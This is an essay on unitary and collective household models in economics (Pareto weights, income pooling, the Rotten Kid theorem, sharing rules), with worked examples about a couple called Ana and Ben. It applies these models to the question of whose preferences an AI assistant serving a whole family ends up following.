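# Unitary and Collective Models of the Household, and What They Imply for AI Assistants That Serve Families

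## The household as a single client

The unitary model and the collective model are two ways economists represent family decisions. In a unitary model, the household behaves as if it were one person with one set of preferences, and its choices do not depend on who earns or holds the money. In a collective model, each member has their own preferences, and the household reaches a compromise that reflects each member's influence. The unitary model was long the standard tool for predicting how families respond to taxes, benefits and prices. Economists began to build alternatives in the 1980s and have since collected a good deal of evidence that what a family buys can depend on who receives the income. Technology companies now offer AI assistants to whole families, and the designers of those assistants face a similar choice between treating a family as one client and treating it as several.

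Suppose Ana and Ben share a home with their 14-year-old child and one AI assistant, which runs the heating, keeps the calendar, orders the shopping and can pay from the couple's joint account. Its instruction is to increase "the household's" control over its life. The assistant replaces the dial in the hall with a schedule that sets each room separately, hour by hour. The household can now produce far more combinations of warm and cool rooms, so it has more control over its heating. But Ben has less, because the schedule is in an app on Ana's phone. He works from home and used to turn the dial when he was cold. Now he has to message Ana, who leaves for work at eight, and wait.

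Not every action divides the family like this. If the assistant notices a failing boiler in October and books a repair, everyone is better off in January. With the joint account, it is less clear who gains. The assistant can build up a reserve by trimming small purchases, so the family can afford more next year, but most of that benefit may go to whichever parent usually decides on large purchases. The child has no access to the account.

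The joint account and the instruction about control are invented, but much of the rest is close to products on sale or in testing. Amazon's customers can use Alexa for the thermostat, the calendar and the shopping lists, and Amazon also lets them schedule purchases such as pet food and detergent. In an example from Amazon, the assistant plans a family dinner around one person's love of pizza, a vegetarian daughter and a partner who avoids gluten. Fortune (2025) reported that Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, wants the assistant to keep track even of restaurants that one family member proposed and another vetoed. An assistant that infers the household's tastes from those vetoes may learn only the tastes of whoever has the last word.

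Google has gone further towards treating the household as a customer. In September 2026 its experimental unit, Google Labs, opened an assistant called CC to groups, beginning with families (Shane, 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*). Up to six people can connect to it (Digital Trends, *Google's new AI agent wants to take the stress out of running a family*), and each chooses which emails, files and calendars to share. CC has its own Google account, and its shared memory keeps facts about the household, such as a regular grocery list, separate from facts about particular people. Google therefore does distinguish between the members in how it handles information. Ana and Ben's child could not join, though, because members must be at least 18 (Lilly, 2026, *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos*). CC could fill in the child's registration forms and put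 sports practice on the calendar even though the child would not be one of its users.

Family members can disagree about very ordinary things. *Plural Voices, Single Agent (2025)* includes an informal trial in which four members of one family sent an assistant incompatible requests at midnight. The child wanted something playful and probably noisy, another member wanted to celebrate, a third was feeling low and wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted the television, lights and music off. No single setting of the lights and music could have satisfied all four. The researchers had asked the family for conflicting requests, so the trial does not show how often such conflicts arise.

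### Preferences, weights and principals

A preference is a ranking of options. Ben prefers a living room at 22 degrees to one at 19, and Ana prefers the reverse. Economists represent such rankings with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options a person prefers. The numbers show only the order and have no natural unit, so Ana's 7 can't be compared with Ben's 5 without an assumption that makes their scales comparable. Preferences need not be selfish. Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017), in *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, a survey of the economic models, distinguish a spouse who cares about the partner's welfare as the partner judges it from one who cares directly about what the partner consumes. In the first case, Ana wants Ben to be comfortable by his own standards, while in the second she may want him to wear a jumper even if he would rather not.

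Now suppose the living room is at 17 degrees. Ignoring the heating bill, Ana and Ben would both be happier at 19. Between 19 and 22, each extra degree pleases Ben and annoys Ana. Any temperature in that range is Pareto-efficient, which means that no change would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. A Pareto-efficient temperature is not necessarily fair, since 19 degrees qualifies even if the room stays there all winter because Ana always gets her way.

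Where the couple ends up within the range depends on their Pareto weights, meaning how much each member's utility counts in the household's decisions. The room stays at 19 if Ana has all the weight and goes to 22 if Ben does. Equal weights put it at 20.5, provided that discomfort grows faster with each degree from the preferred temperature, and in the same way for both. In a collective model the couple always reaches some Pareto-efficient choice, but the weights can shift, for instance when Ben's income rises. Ana and Ben can have separate preferences in a unitary model too. As Jayachandran and Voena (2025) point out in *Women's Power in the Household*, a review of research on poorer countries, a household is also unitary if its weights never respond to incomes, wages or other influences on its decisions.

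In the economics of delegation, a principal is the person or group on whose behalf somebody else acts, as a home owner is the principal of the estate agent who sells the house. The usual assumption is that an AI assistant has one principal, and *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption to the way developers build language models. The standard message format has a single role for "the user", so when several people write, the software typically puts their names in front of their messages and merges everything into that role. The usual training methods reinforce the assumption by reducing people's judgements of an answer to one score. A family assistant built on such a model therefore starts by treating the household as roughly unitary, even if its designers never considered families.

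Research on loyalty in AI agents has mostly concerned conflicts between a principal and outsiders. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On? (2026)* deals with agents that represent a principal to other people, for example by disputing a phone bill with a company. The agent has to stay loyal to the customer even if the company's employee flatters it or invents a deadline. That may be hard in practice, but it is clear who the customer is, whereas Ana and Ben are the principal together and the conflict is between them.

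A bystander is someone an assistant affects while serving another person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. If Ana had installed the heating app only for herself, Ben would be a bystander. Calling the household the principal makes him part of the principal instead, but he still cannot turn up the heating.

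### Two senses of "empowerment"

The instruction to Ana and Ben's assistant mentions control, which has an established measure in computer science called empowerment. An agent's empowerment is how much information, in bits, its actions carry about later states of its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in the house, because it is good to have the option. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues use the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where the one with a key has more empowerment even if it never opens the door.

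This makes the measure attractive as a goal for an assistant, since a designer can ask the assistant to widen a person's options without knowing what the person wants. But because the measure ignores what the person wants, it also counts options they have no use for. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can choose an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might hold, instead of one that would let the person attain all of those goals. In Ana and Ben's house, forty colour-changing light bulbs would add far more distinguishable states than a reliable lift to the doctor.

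In development economics, "empowerment" is an older and looser word that usually concerns women. Jayachandran and Voena avoid it. They write that many authors use it as a synonym for women's overall status in society. Citing the economist Naila Kabeer, they add that even in narrower uses it can mean either the power a person has now or the process of gaining it. They prefer "power", which they define as a woman's degree of influence over her household's choices. They distinguish power from agency, the capacity to make choices. A woman may have agency in matters that concern only herself, but she has power in their sense only if her choices also shape outcomes for other people.

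Here, "household power" means this influence over the household's choices, whichever member has it, and "empowerment" means only the formal measure. Jayachandran and Voena note that household power is finite, so if Ana's share of influence over the couple's decisions grows, Ben's shrinks. Empowerment has no fixed total, so it can increase for the whole household. Separate thermostats in the bedroom and the study, one for each of them, could raise both Ana's and Ben's empowerment without changing their household power. Conversely, if Ben loses his job and Ana begins to settle every large purchase, her household power rises, although the family as a whole can do less than before.

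The economists' concept is also too narrow for the example. Jayachandran and Voena limit their review to married or cohabiting opposite-sex couples in low- and middle-income countries, which excludes relations between parents and a 14-year-old.

### Why economics is a possible precedent

Economists, too, began by treating the family as one agent. Chiappori and Mazzocco call this unitary model a natural starting point because it is tractable, simple to test and easy to estimate, but they add that whether it describes households well is a separate question. Some of its early users had doubts. In a 1956 passage that Jayachandran and Voena quote, Paul Samuelson thought it unlikely that one person controlled spending in a modern Western family, and slightly less unrealistic to assume some kind of family consensus. Chiappori and Mazzocco also state an objection of principle, that "Individuals,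 not groups, have preferences". They accept talk of household preferences only when someone has derived those preferences from the members' own and a process by which the members decide.

That objection concerns method, but the unitary model also makes predictions that can be tested against household data. Mexico and Brazil, for example, have both run large programmes that pay poor families on condition that their children attend school. The unitary model predicts that a household will behave the same way whether the money goes to the mother, the father or both, because only the total counts. Economists could test this because governments have sent such payments to particular parents, and researchers have run trials that gave cash grants to men in some households and to women in others. The results often went against the unitary model, which is why so much later work starts from the individual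 members.

Economists have decades of records of what real families bought, and those families had no formal ranks to determine who decided. Research on AI assistants has little comparable evidence. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 language models with several users at once, but the users were fictional office staff, each with an authority level from 1 to 10. When a chief executive and an engineer gave conflicting orders, the correct answer followed from their ranks, which Ana and Ben don't have.

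The unitary model may still be the wrong kind of precedent for an AI assistant. The model describes what Ana and Ben do, so it can be right or wrong about them. The instruction to their assistant sets an aim, which no record of purchases can show to be false, and designers can choose that aim without studying families. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective for AI systems that serve many people. Its axiom of individualism requires that any total depend only on the power of each individual, meaning that person's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The axiom is a judgement about what should count, so it would stand even if every family spent its money like a single person.

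It is also unclear what a designer should conclude from either result of the economists' test. Suppose Ana and Ben's spending stays the same whichever of them receives a bonus. They may agree about everything, or Ana may decide everything, since the unitary model also fits a family with one benevolent ruler. If their spending does change with the recipient, the unitary model fails, but both may still want an assistant that looks after their shared interests, such as a working boiler and a paid mortgage. Does a finding about how families behave bear on what an assistant should aim at, and if so, what further premise connects the two?

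## When a family can be modelled as one decision maker

What a designer could learn from Ana and Ben's spending depends on what it takes for a couple to spend like one person. Economists have three main explanations of how people with different tastes could do so, and each relies on strong assumptions.

### One budget and one utility function

Suppose a family has N members, and member i has an income of yi. In the version of the unitary model that Jayachandran and Voena set out, the family adds these incomes up to a total, Y, and solves a single problem:

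maximise U(x1, ..., xN, Q)

subject to p(x1 + ... + xN) + qQ ≤ Y

Here xi is what member i consumes alone, such as Ben's lunches. Q is a public good, such as a warm living room, which several members enjoy at once. Private goods have price p, and the public good has price q. The function U ranks every combination of lunches and warmth, and the family picks the highest-ranked combination it can afford.

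The family's purchases therefore depend on p, q and Y. Individual incomes matter only through their sum, which explains the first prediction, about payments to mothers and fathers. Economists call it income pooling. Vermeulen (2000), in *Collective Household Models*, writes it as an equality of derivatives: an extra euro of Ana's nonlabour income changes the demand for each good by exactly as much as an extra euro of Ben's. The prediction covers only nonlabour income because a rise in Ana's hourly wage not only brings in money but also makes an hour of her free time more expensive. Even a unitary couple may therefore respond differently to a rise in her wage than to a rise in his.

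The second prediction, Slutsky symmetry, concerns prices. Suppose the price of tea rises by 10 cents and the household receives just enough extra money to stay as satisfied as before. If it now buys two more packets of coffee a year, a 10-cent rise in the price of coffee, compensated in the same way, must lead it to buy about two more packets of tea. In economists' terms, compensated cross-price effects are equal. The prediction also applies to working hours, since a wage is the price of free time. A compensated rise in Ana's wage must change Ben's hours by as much as an equal compensated rise in his wage changes hers.

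For one person, this is true because of how prices affect the least money needed to reach a given level of satisfaction. If the price of coffee rises by a cent, that sum rises by about a cent for every packet bought, so the quantity of coffee is the derivative of the sum with respect to the price of coffee. The response of coffee purchases to the price of tea and the response of tea purchases to the price of coffee are then both second derivatives of the sum, taken in opposite orders. The order doesn't matter, so the two responses are equal. But the argument requires holding a single level of satisfaction constant. Ana and Ben have two, and a change in prices might also change whose satisfaction counts for more.

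Chiappori and Donni (2009), in *Non-unitary Models of Household Behavior*, attribute much of the model's long success to these predictions. Economists can test the model against data on purchases. If the data don't refute it, they can infer the household's preferences from its purchases and estimate how a policy affects its behaviour and welfare. This requires only data on the household as a whole, which is usually all that is available. For example, a survey may record that Ana and Ben bought four bottles of wine, but it will rarely record who drank them.

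Economists were slow to give up the unitary model. According to Vermeulen, when tests rejected Slutsky symmetry, many researchers blamed poor data or the equations they had fitted. He suggests that tests that rejected income pooling did more to make them reconsider whether a household was one decision maker. Chiappori and Mazzocco point out that income pooling is also easier to test, because it does not require data in which prices vary.

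Even if U fits well, we would still have to derive it from Ana's and Ben's own utility functions to answer the objection that only individuals have preferences.

### Samuelson's family consensus

Economists often drew indifference curves for whole countries, as if a country had tastes. Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, offered a proof that such community curves do not exist, and then took up the family as what he called a parable. His proposal was that the members agree on a welfare index, W(u1, u2), which ranks combinations of their utilities. The household's utility function is then

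U(x1, x2, Q) = W(u1(x1, Q), u2(x2, Q))

Suppose Ana and Ben have €600 a month for personal spending and agree that they are equally deserving. If their tastes for spending are alike, each gets €300, so whoever earns the money gives half to the other. *A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker, 1974) quotes Samuelson's requirement that the family reallocate income to "keep each member's dollar expenditure of equal ethical worth". The split does not have to be equal. A 70–30 split would also work, provided it stays the same whoever earns the €600.

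The consensus does not produce a unitary household if the weights respond to income. If Ben loses his job and Ana starts to feel that the money is mostly hers, the couple may still agree on everything they buy, but they no longer maximise the same W. Chiappori and Donni call the condition that weights not respond to income particularly restrictive. It requires either that the members do not bargain at all or that their bargaining positions do not depend on their wages or incomes.

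After suggesting a family consensus, Samuelson added in parentheses that Kenneth Arrow might one day prove it impossible. Arrow had shown that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, including that nobody dictates the result. Vermeulen uses the theorem against Samuelson's family consensus, but it applies only to rules that work for all possible rankings and use nothing except rankings. Ana and Ben need an index only for their own two sets of preferences, and they can build it by comparing how much each of them gains. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a consensus between them, although it does undermine any assumption that groups automatically have one.

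Becker's complaint seems more serious. He finds Samuelson's brief discussion unclear about how a consensus ties the members' preferences together. Samuelson assumes the index without explaining how a couple would arrive at it or why they would keep to it when their circumstances change.

Even if a consensus exists, economists cannot identify it from household data. Chiappori and Mazzocco show that many combinations of W, u1 and u2 produce the same purchases and working hours. Ana may have a lot of free time because she values it highly or because the household gives great weight to her wishes. Since Ana and Ben pay the same price for wine, their purchases also do not show how they divide it. Writing the individual utilities into the model answers the objection of principle, but it does not help economists measure inequality between Ana and Ben.

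### Becker's head of the family

Becker tried to explain how a family comes to act as one decision maker. In his model one member, the "head", who can be of any age or sex, cares about the welfare of all the others and gives money to each of them. The family's utility function is then the same as the head's, because the head's gifts determine how much each member can spend. Becker insists that this does not make the head a dictator, since the gifts are voluntary and a head who gained full control over everyone's consumption would not change it.

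Suppose Ana is the head and earns €4,000 a month, while Ben earns €1,000. Ben is selfish, and his utility is just the amount he spends. Ana ranks outcomes by multiplying the amount she spends by the amount he spends. For any total, that product is largest when they spend the same amount, so she gives him €1,500 and each spends €2,500.

| Situation | Ana's income | Ben's income | Ana's gift | Ana spends | Ben spends |
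|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| €500 of income moves from Ana to Ben | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Ben does the school run | 4,300 | 800 | 1,750 | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| Ben earns more than Ana | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Ben earns more and does the school run | 2,300 | 2,800 | 0 | 2,300 | 2,800 |

The second row shows income pooling. When €500 of income moves from Ana to Ben, she cuts her gift by €500 and nobody's spending changes.

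The third row illustrates Becker's Rotten Kid theorem. If Ben takes over the school run, he loses €200 of his own earnings, but Ana can work longer and earn €300 more. The couple's total income rises by €100, Ana divides it evenly as before, and Ben ends up €50 better off, so he does the school run even though he cares only about himself. If it cost him €300 and brought Ana only €200, their total income would fall and he would refuse. According to the theorem, even selfish members will act to maximise family income as long as the head gives to everyone. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) gives a short proof for members who care only about a single consumption good. After the gifts, each member's consumption depends only on the family's total income. If the head gives everyone more when there is more to share, each member gains from raising the total.

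The last two rows show what happens when the head has too little money. Ana would like to take €500 from Ben to even things out, but she can only give, so she gives nothing and each of them spends what they earn. Moving income between them now changes what each can spend. Ben also refuses the school run, because it would cost him €200 and Ana would not make up the loss. Bergstrom's proof assumes that the head is rich enough to give something to every member, whatever the members do. That may be reasonable for parents with young children, but it is a much stronger assumption for two adults with similar salaries.

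Members also care about things other than money. Suppose Ana again earns €4,000, and Ben considers taking Fridays off. This would cut his income by €500, but the free time would make him enjoy each euro 15% more. If he works on Fridays, his utility is 2,500. If he takes them off, Ana divides the remaining €4,500 evenly and he gets €2,250, which gives him a utility of 2,587.5. He therefore takes Fridays off, and Ana has €250 less to spend.

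Both would be better off if Ben worked on Fridays and Ana gave him enough to spend €2,600, which would leave her €2,400. But once he has done the work, she would rather split the money evenly, and he knows that. Chiappori and Mazzocco stress this lack of commitment. If Ana could commit in advance to a schedule of gifts, she could make every gift depend on Ben's behaviour and would not need the theorem.

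In 1989, in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom worked out which preferences avoid the problem. Let a stand for everyone's actions, such as working hours or the school run, and xi for member i's spending. Each member's utility must have the form

A(a)xi + Bi(a)

The term Bi can differ between members, so Ben may enjoy a free Friday and Ana may not. But A must be the same for everyone, so an action that makes a euro more valuable to Ben must make it equally more valuable to Ana. Ben's 15% breaks this rule, but the rule would hold if a free Friday were worth €400 to him however much he spent. Ana would then count the €400 as part of his welfare and reduce her gift, and Ben would decide that a day at home was not worth €500 of lost income.

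*The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) shows that the theorem can hold under a looser condition on the members' utilities, provided the head also treats those utilities as substitutes for one another. Bergstrom's 2005 article lists further cases in which the theorem fails, such as when members choose between spending now and later, or when a couple faces an all-or-nothing decision about moving house or having a child. Becker also noted that his results hold in full only if the head is content to give money. If Ana wants Ben to have a gym membership that he would never buy himself, and she pays for it directly, a change in who receives the income can alter what they buy.

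Even where the theorem holds, everyone serves the family's interest as the head sees it. In one of Becker's examples, the head reads in bed only if he values the reading more than he values the sleep his wife loses. Becker argues that she gains too, because the head will more than compensate her, but this conclusion depends on the same assumptions about gifts as the rest of the model.

### Transferable utility

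A couple will also behave like one person, even without a fixed consensus or a generous head, if their decisions are Pareto-efficient and their preferences have a property called transferable utility. Bergstrom (1995) explains in *A Survey of Theories of the Family* that members of such a household can redistribute utility among themselves like apples or bananas. With suitably chosen utility scales, if Ana gives up one unit of utility, Ben can gain exactly one. A graph of the best combinations they can reach is then a straight line with a slope of −1, and a change in prices or income shifts the line without changing its slope.

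In one of Bergstrom's examples, a household has $10 to spend on private goods and a public good, such as heating, both at $1 a unit. Let Ana's utility be xA + √Q and Ben's xB + 3√Q, where xA and xB are their private goods and Q is the amount of heating, so Ben cares more about heating. A dollar spent on private goods adds 1 to their combined utility, and a dollar spent on heating adds more than 1 until Q reaches 4. That leaves $6 for private goods, and their utilities add up to 14. If Ana gets $5 of the $6, each has a utility of 7. If she gets $1, she has 3 and Ben has 11. In both cases the household buys four units of heating and six of private goods.

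Influence therefore determines how the $6 is divided without affecting what the household buys, at least while both members keep some money for themselves. An economist who saw only the totals would conclude that this couple pools its income, even if Ana's share jumped from $1 to $5 whenever the money came in her name. An assistant that learned the family's preferences from its orders would also miss this change in Ana's share.

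In another of Bergstrom's examples, influence does affect what the couple buys. Suppose they have $300 and could buy a sofa for $200. Without the sofa, each gets one unit of utility per dollar of private spending. With it, Ana gets two units per dollar and Ben gets four. If all the private spending goes to Ana, she prefers not to buy the sofa, because $300 without it gives her 300 units and $100 with it gives her only 200. If it all goes to Ben, he prefers to buy the sofa, because he gets 400 units with it and only 300 without it. Either decision is efficient, and the couple's choice depends on whose utility counts for more.

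When all goods are private, transferable utility allows Ana and Ben to like different things, but they must spend an extra dollar in the same way. If Ana would spend hers on books and Ben would spend his on fishing tackle, moving a dollar from one to the other changes what the household buys. Chiappori and Mazzocco report a similar condition for households that also share public goods. The value of an extra dollar of private spending can depend on prices and on public goods, such as how warm the living room is, but it must be the same for both members when their utilities are measured on suitably chosen scales. Bergstrom's condition for Becker's Rotten Kid theorem is a version of this requirement in which members' actions take the place of public goods, so the theorem does not avoid the restrictions on preferences that transferable utility imposes.

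### Which households count as unitary

The word "unitary" has no agreed definition. In the common usage, which Chiappori and Mazzocco follow, a household is unitary if it has one utility function that does not depend on prices, incomes or distribution factors. A distribution factor is anything that shifts the members' influence without changing preferences, prices or the household budget. A household that is unitary in this sense must pool its income. Browning, Chiappori and Lechène, cited by Chiappori and Donni, suggest calling a household unitary whenever its purchases satisfy Slutsky symmetry and the related conditions that one person's purchases would satisfy. Under their definition, income pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a household to be unitary.

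Suppose Ana's weight in the couple's decisions is 0.6 when the child benefit goes to her and 0.4 when it goes to Ben, and nothing else affects it. The couple do not pool their income. But while Ana receives the payment, their weights are constant, so they respond to every change in prices like one person with fixed tastes. If the payment switches to Ben, they respond like a person with different fixed tastes. An economist could treat who receives the payment as something that changes the household's tastes, much as age does, and keep the rest of the standard theory. On the proposed definition, this couple is unitary, so a household can be unitary without pooling its income.

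The weights could instead ignore who receives the money but shift with the size of the budget, so that Ana has more say in good years. The couple would still pool their income, but extra money would change both what they can afford and how much each partner's preferences count, so in general their purchases would not satisfy Slutsky symmetry. Pooling income is therefore not enough for a couple to be modelled as one decision maker. The economists who proposed the definition found it hard to imagine a couple whose weights depended only on prices and total spending. It is easier to picture a couple who pool their incomes but whose decisions shift when a new divorce law improves one partner's prospects outside the marriage.

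The choice between the two definitions affects only what we conclude when a couple fails the income pooling test, not how we expect any of these couples to behave. Under the common definition, used here, failing the test shows that the household is not unitary. Passing doesn't prove that it is, since the couple in the divorce example would pass and still not be unitary. Under the other definition, a couple could count as unitary even if their priorities changed depending on who was named on a payment. Ana and Ben want to know whose preferences their assistant would be following, so that definition would hide the change that matters most to them.

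## Individual preferences and Pareto weights

To find out whose preferences a couple's spending follows, economists need a model that represents each partner's preferences separately. Pierre-André Chiappori proposed the collective model in papers of 1988 and 1992, and in 1998 he and Martin Browning worked out what it implies for a household's purchases. The model allows Ana and Ben to decide by bargaining, following custom or taking turns, as long as the result is Pareto-efficient and they reach the same decision whenever their circumstances are the same. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) stress in *Preferences and decision making*, a draft textbook chapter, that a couple can still have plenty of conflict over who gets what, as long as they don't waste money.

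### A weighted sum of utilities

One way to find an efficient choice is to fix the utility that Ana must get and look for the affordable option that gives Ben the most. Let λ be the utility that Ben would lose, at the margin, for each extra unit that went to Ana. If extra spending adds less and less to each person's utility, the couple's choice also maximises λuA + uB. Dividing by 1 + λ gives two weights that add up to one, so the couple acts as if it were solving this problem:

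maximise μuA + (1 − μ)uB, subject to the household budget

Here μ is Ana's Pareto weight, and it can depend on prices, total income and distribution factors.

Suppose Ana and Ben have a combined income of €4,000 a month. They spend xA on Ana, xB on Ben and Q on their child, and their utilities are

uA = ln xA + 2 ln Q

uB = ln xB + ln Q

Both want to spend money on the child, but Ana cares about it twice as much as Ben does, relative to her own spending. The weighted sum of their utilities is

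μ ln xA + (1 − μ) ln xB + (1 + μ) ln Q

Because the utilities are logarithmic, the couple spends on each item in proportion to the coefficient on its logarithm. The coefficients add up to 2 + μ, so Ana gets μ/(2 + μ) of the budget, Ben gets (1 − μ)/(2 + μ) and the child gets (1 + μ)/(2 + μ).

Now let Ana's weight equal her share of the couple's income.

| Ana's income | Ben's income | Ana's weight | Spent on Ana | Spent on Ben | Spent on the child |
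|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.25 | 444 | 1,333 | 2,222 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 800 | 800 | 2,400 |

The couple's total income, their tastes and the prices they face are the same in both rows. But moving €1,000 of income from Ben to Ana raises spending on the child by €178 and reduces Ben's own spending by €533. Income pooling fails because the transfer also gives Ana more influence over how the couple spends its money.

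If Ana's weight stayed at 0.25 whoever earned the money, the couple would always maximise 0.25 ln xA + 0.75 ln xB + 1.25 ln Q. This is a single utility function with fixed coefficients, so the household would be unitary and would spend as in the first row. The unitary model is therefore a special case of the collective model.

The extra spending on the child depends on the difference in tastes. If Ana's utility were ln xA + ln Q, the couple would have transferable utility and would spend €2,000 on the child at either weight. The shift in income would then only move €500 of private spending from Ben to Ana.

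Most real changes in income also change the couple's total. Suppose Ana's income rises from €1,000 to €2,000 a month while Ben's stays at €3,000. Her share of their income rises from 25% to 40%. If her weight stayed at 0.25, the couple would now spend €556 on her, €1,667 on him and €2,778 on the child. With her weight at 0.4, they spend €833, €1,250 and €2,917. Jayachandran and Voena call the effect of this change in weight a "balance of power" effect. Here it is large enough that the couple spends less on Ben than before, although the family is richer. He is still better off by his own utility function, because the child gets almost €700 more.

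### The sharing rule

Pareto weights are abstract, so economists often prefer to describe a couple's decisions in terms of money. If Ana and Ben care only about their own private spending, we can describe any efficient choice as if they made it in two stages, even if they never actually did. In the first stage they divide the money between them, and in the second each spends their part as they like. The way they divide the money is called the sharing rule.

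If the couple also has a child, they can first decide how much to spend on the child and then divide what remains. With Ana's weight at 0.25, they set aside €2,222 for the child and split the other €1,778 into €444 for her and €1,333 for him. *Individual-Level Inequality* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2026), a review of how economists measure welfare within households, calls this a conditional sharing rule. The rule leaves out the benefit each parent gets from the money spent on the child, even though that spending is more than half of the budget.

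A broader sharing rule also includes spending on the child, at each parent's own valuation. In the first row of the table, Ana would give up 40 cents of her own spending for one more euro spent on the child, and Ben would give up 60 cents. These valuations, called Lindahl prices, add up to the one euro it costs, as they must if the couple's choice is efficient. Ana's share of the €2,222 spent on the child is therefore €889, which brings her total to €1,333 out of €4,000. In the second row, the prices are 67 cents for Ana and 33 cents for Ben, and her total is €2,400.

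The review describes a third measure, the income a person would need to be as well off living alone. For Ana and Ben, this is the income each would need if paying for the child alone.

| Measure | Ana earns 1,000 | Ana earns 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's share of private spending | 25% | 50% |
| Ana's share including the child, at Lindahl prices | 33% | 60% |
| Income Ana would need alone | 2,456 | 3,145 |
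| Income Ben would need alone | 3,443 | 2,771 |

The incomes in the last two rows add up to more than €4,000 because both parents benefit from the same spending on the child. Ana gains on every measure when she earns more, but the measures differ on whether the couple is equal when both earn the same. They are equal by private spending, but Ana gets more at Lindahl prices because the household spends so much on what she values most.

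A change in the sharing rule does not always mean that influence has shifted. *The collective model* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) points out that prices and income can change how a couple divides its money even if the Pareto weights are constant. For example, if fishing tackle becomes more expensive, a couple with fixed weights might give Ben a larger share to compensate. Distribution factors are more informative about influence because they can affect the sharing rule only by changing the weights.

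### Distribution factors and two tests

Divorce law is a standard example of a distribution factor. A law that entitles Ana to more of the couple's assets after a divorce changes neither their tastes nor what they can afford while they stay together. The ratio of women to men among potential partners is another, since Ana would find it easier to remarry where women are scarce. Who receives a government transfer is also a distribution factor if the total stays the same. Jayachandran and Voena also include laws that require a wife to get her husband's consent for certain decisions. Ana's hourly wage does not qualify, because it is also the price of her free time.

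In 2002, Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix found in American data that wives received a larger share of household resources where women were scarcer or divorce laws favoured women more. According to Cherchye and colleagues, these factors also had sizeable effects on the couples' working hours.

The collective model predicts that all distribution factors change purchases in the same proportions, because they all work through the same weight. Economists call this distribution-factor proportionality. In the example, raising Ana's weight from 0.5 to 0.51 adds about €13 to her spending and €6 to the child's, and takes about €19 from Ben's. Suppose a transfer to Ana raises her weight by 0.01 and a new divorce law raises it by 0.02. The law must have about twice the effect of the transfer on every item. If it had twice the effect on Ana's clothes but five times the effect on the child's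 shoes, one weight could not explain both changes, and the model would fail.

Another test of the collective model uses spending on one item to gauge each partner's influence. If spending on the child's shoes responds to Ana's Pareto weight, an economist who knows that amount and the couple's total spending should predict their wine purchases no better after learning which divorce law applies to them.

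A second restriction concerns prices and is a looser version of Slutsky symmetry. Because a change in prices can also change Ana's weight, the compensated response of good i to the price of good j is

Sij = σij + ai vj

The first term, σij, is the response at a fixed weight, which is symmetric as before. The second multiplies ai, the effect of Ana's weight on purchases of good i, by vj, the effect of a compensated rise in price j on her weight. If a rise in the price of tea would lead the couple to buy two more packets of coffee at a fixed weight, but also raises Ana's weight enough to add another three, they buy five more. An equal rise in the price of coffee that leaves her weight unchanged leads them to buy only two more packets of tea.

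The second terms for all goods and prices form a table of rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of every other row. Economists call the prediction "symmetry plus rank one". With ten goods, the table has a hundred terms, but ten values of a and ten of v produce them all. The restriction is so strong because two people have only one relative weight, however many things they buy. The values of a must also match the pattern of changes that distribution factors cause, so a couple's response to one of these factors, such as a reform of divorce law, can help an economist predict how the couple will respond to prices.

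This test needs prices for more goods than just tea and coffee, since any two-by-two table is the sum of a symmetric table and one of rank one. Larger households require still more goods. With three decision makers there are two relative weights, and the departure from symmetry can have rank two. In principle, economists could test whether Ana and Ben's 14-year-old takes part in decisions. If the departure had rank two, they could reject the view that only the parents decide. A rank of one would not prove that the child has no influence, because the child's influence and a parent's might have the same effects on purchases.

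These tests can also be too easy to pass. According to *Empirical issues for the collective model* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010), proportionality is the model's only testable prediction when prices do not vary. Proportionality compares the effects of different distribution factors, so if there is only one, no purchases could contradict the model unless economists also made assumptions about tastes. Passing the test does not prove that a couple cooperates, either. *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* (Chiappori and Naidoo) shows that when prices are constant, any pattern of spending that fits its model of noncooperative spouses also fits the collective model.

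### What household data can reveal

Surveys rarely record who in a household consumed what, but many record how long each person works. Economists find free time useful because it belongs to one person. If Ana and Ben consume only private goods, a change in Ana's wage can affect Ben's working hours only by changing how much money he gets from the household.

Suppose an extra €100 of household nonlabour income leads Ben to work one hour less a month, and a €1 rise in Ana's hourly wage leads him to work two hours less. The rise in her wage must then add as much to his share as €200 of extra nonlabour income. By making the same comparison for Ana and requiring the two results to be consistent, economists can work out how the sharing rule changes with wages and income.

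Researchers can't work out the level of the sharing rule. If Ana and Ben have €1,000 of nonlabour income, Ben might get €300 of it or €700. We could add €100 to his share in every situation, take €100 from Ana's, and adjust their assumed preferences so that each works the same hours and their total spending stays the same. No data on hours and household spending would distinguish the two versions, so the sharing rule is known only up to a constant.

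Cherchye and colleagues describe the constant as irrelevant to welfare, because both versions imply the same effect of a change in wages or income on each person's utility. That is enough to judge whether a reform made Ana better or worse off. But to say whether she gets less than Ben, or whether she is poor, economists also need the level, which requires more data or stronger assumptions.

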